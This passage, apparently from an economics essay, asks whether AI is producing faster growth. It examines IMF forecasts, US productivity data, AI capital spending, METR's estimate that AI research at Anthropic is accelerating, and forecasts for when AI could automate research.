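The newest figures for world output come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October. According to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the IMF expects growth to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026 and recover to 3.4% in 2027. It expects the United States, where much of the AI boom is happening, to grow by 2.3% in both years. World growth is now slightly below its 2000–2019 average of about 3.7% a year.

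War in the Middle East explains part of the slowdown. The IMF estimates that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has taken about 0.3 percentage points off world growth in 2026. By that estimate, growth without the closure would be about 3.4%, still an ordinary rate.

Output per hour outside farming in the United States rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the late 1940s and well below the 3% or so of the decade after 1995. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, which means that the other three quarters averaged only about 1.6%.

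Neither series has left its usual range. This rules out explosive growth already under way, but it is weak evidence about the next few years, because the feedback involves several steps and output is the last to change.

### Money into AI workers

The first step in the restored feedback is spending output on AI workers, and this is clearly happening. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The 2026 figure is about 2.3% of US output, or 0.6% of world output, though some of the money goes to things other than AI. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation of 30% growth, 20% of output goes to AI workers.

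Investment counts as output when firms make it, whether or not the data centres prove useful. The four companies' extra $330 billion in 2026 equals about 1% of US output. That is roughly the most it could add directly to US growth, and the actual contribution must be smaller because many of the chips are imported and some of the increase reflects higher prices. Globally, imports cancel out, and the $330 billion is a little under 0.3% of output. This is about the size of the IMF's estimate of the damage from the closed strait, which fits the view of IMF economists, reported by Kurtenbach (2026) in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, that the AI boom is offsetting the harm from higher oil and gas prices.

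Epoch AI also estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves roughly every three months, while Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that hardware prices halve every two and a half years. In one of Epoch's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

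Such figures overstate how fast the supply of useful AI workers is growing, because they hold ability fixed, while the most valuable work needs the newest and most expensive models. Even so, this link is the best documented of the three, with spending rising and each dollar buying more.

### AI workers into ideas

AI can produce some important ideas. In November 2026, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

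In the same month, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), a test with much less favourable results. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded their work by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

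The two results are compatible. A mathematical problem is stated in advance, and other people or a computer program can check the answer. Much of Epoch's work is deciding what to ask and which results matter, and those decisions are weak links in Jones and Tonetti's terms.

The feedback should appear first in AI research, because AI developers use their own models all day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the most direct measurement so far in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

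METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

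METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, with the rest coming from things such as extra computing power. Outsiders cannot properly check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index is also an uncertain measure of progress, because gaining twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down.

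Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. The policy sets this threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. Anthropic had said only that it might soon cross the threshold. Cotra may well be right, but METR's interval includes values both below and above two.

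### From a faster laboratory to a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They stress that this effect is much larger than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase when people work faster.

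They then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
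| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The second method depends on how one extrapolates a speed-up. For programmers, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) subtracts 1 from the speed-up and estimates how long the remainder takes to double. Someone who works 1.5 times as fast with AI has a remainder of 0.5. Two doublings raise it to 2, which means that person works three times as fast. The estimate relies on people's judgement of their own speed, which may be too generous.

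The agreement among the dates is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from one company over about a year. In August, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November was less than 4% even under the group's most aggressive model. Such a surprise is a reason to revise the model, as Lifland and colleagues did, but also to suspect the measurement.

A doubling in the pace of progress could be the start of hyperbolic growth or a single step up to a faster exponential. The long-run data leave the same ambiguity about the Industrial Revolution. Only a further rise in the pace would distinguish the two, and METR has published one measurement.

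### Ideas into output

The last link, from ideas to output, is the least documented. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds measurable productivity gains within narrow tasks but calls the evidence for whole economies "early and mixed". Hou (后, 2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, reports that the IMF thinks AI has so far boosted demand, through investment, and that it is not yet clear whether higher productivity will follow.

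Official statistics could be missing some of the gains, as Nordhaus's sixth test allows. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in benefits from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, or about half a percent of US output. Even if all of that had appeared since the end of 2022, it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

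Gains from AI may take time. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis produces nothing for sale, and a faster AI laboratory raises output elsewhere only after other firms have reorganised their work around its models. Present data cannot show whether gains are merely delayed or whether the tasks left to people are holding the economy back, as Jones and Tonetti expect.

### Forecasts that the next few years can test

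The IMF's economists expect ordinary growth, with a modest gain if AI investment pays off unusually well. In that case, world output in 2029 would be 0.6% higher than in their main forecast, according to the China Securities Journal's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year over three years.

Superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) and AI researchers have mostly predicted when AI will reach certain capabilities rather than how fast the economy will grow. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that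 AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The milestones differ a little, but not enough to explain a gap of about twenty years.

A rough calculation shows how the early date could affect output. Suppose white-collar tasks have a weight of one half in the economy, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and AI makes white-collar tasks almost free. Output can then double if no one changes jobs, or quadruple if everyone moves to the remaining tasks. Over ten years, that is growth of 7% to 15% a year, which is well below Davidson's threshold but clearly above the IMF's forecast.

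A good test would therefore be to average American productivity growth over 2027 to 2029 and repeat METR's measurement. If AI research speeds up several times more and productivity grows by 5% a year or faster, the feedback is probably working through the whole economy. If research speeds up but productivity growth stays near 2%, the obstacle lies between ideas and output, and the case for bottlenecks or long delays becomes much stronger. If the speed-up in research stays near twofold, the feedback is failing at an earlier step, and the forecasts for 2027 will have been wrong.
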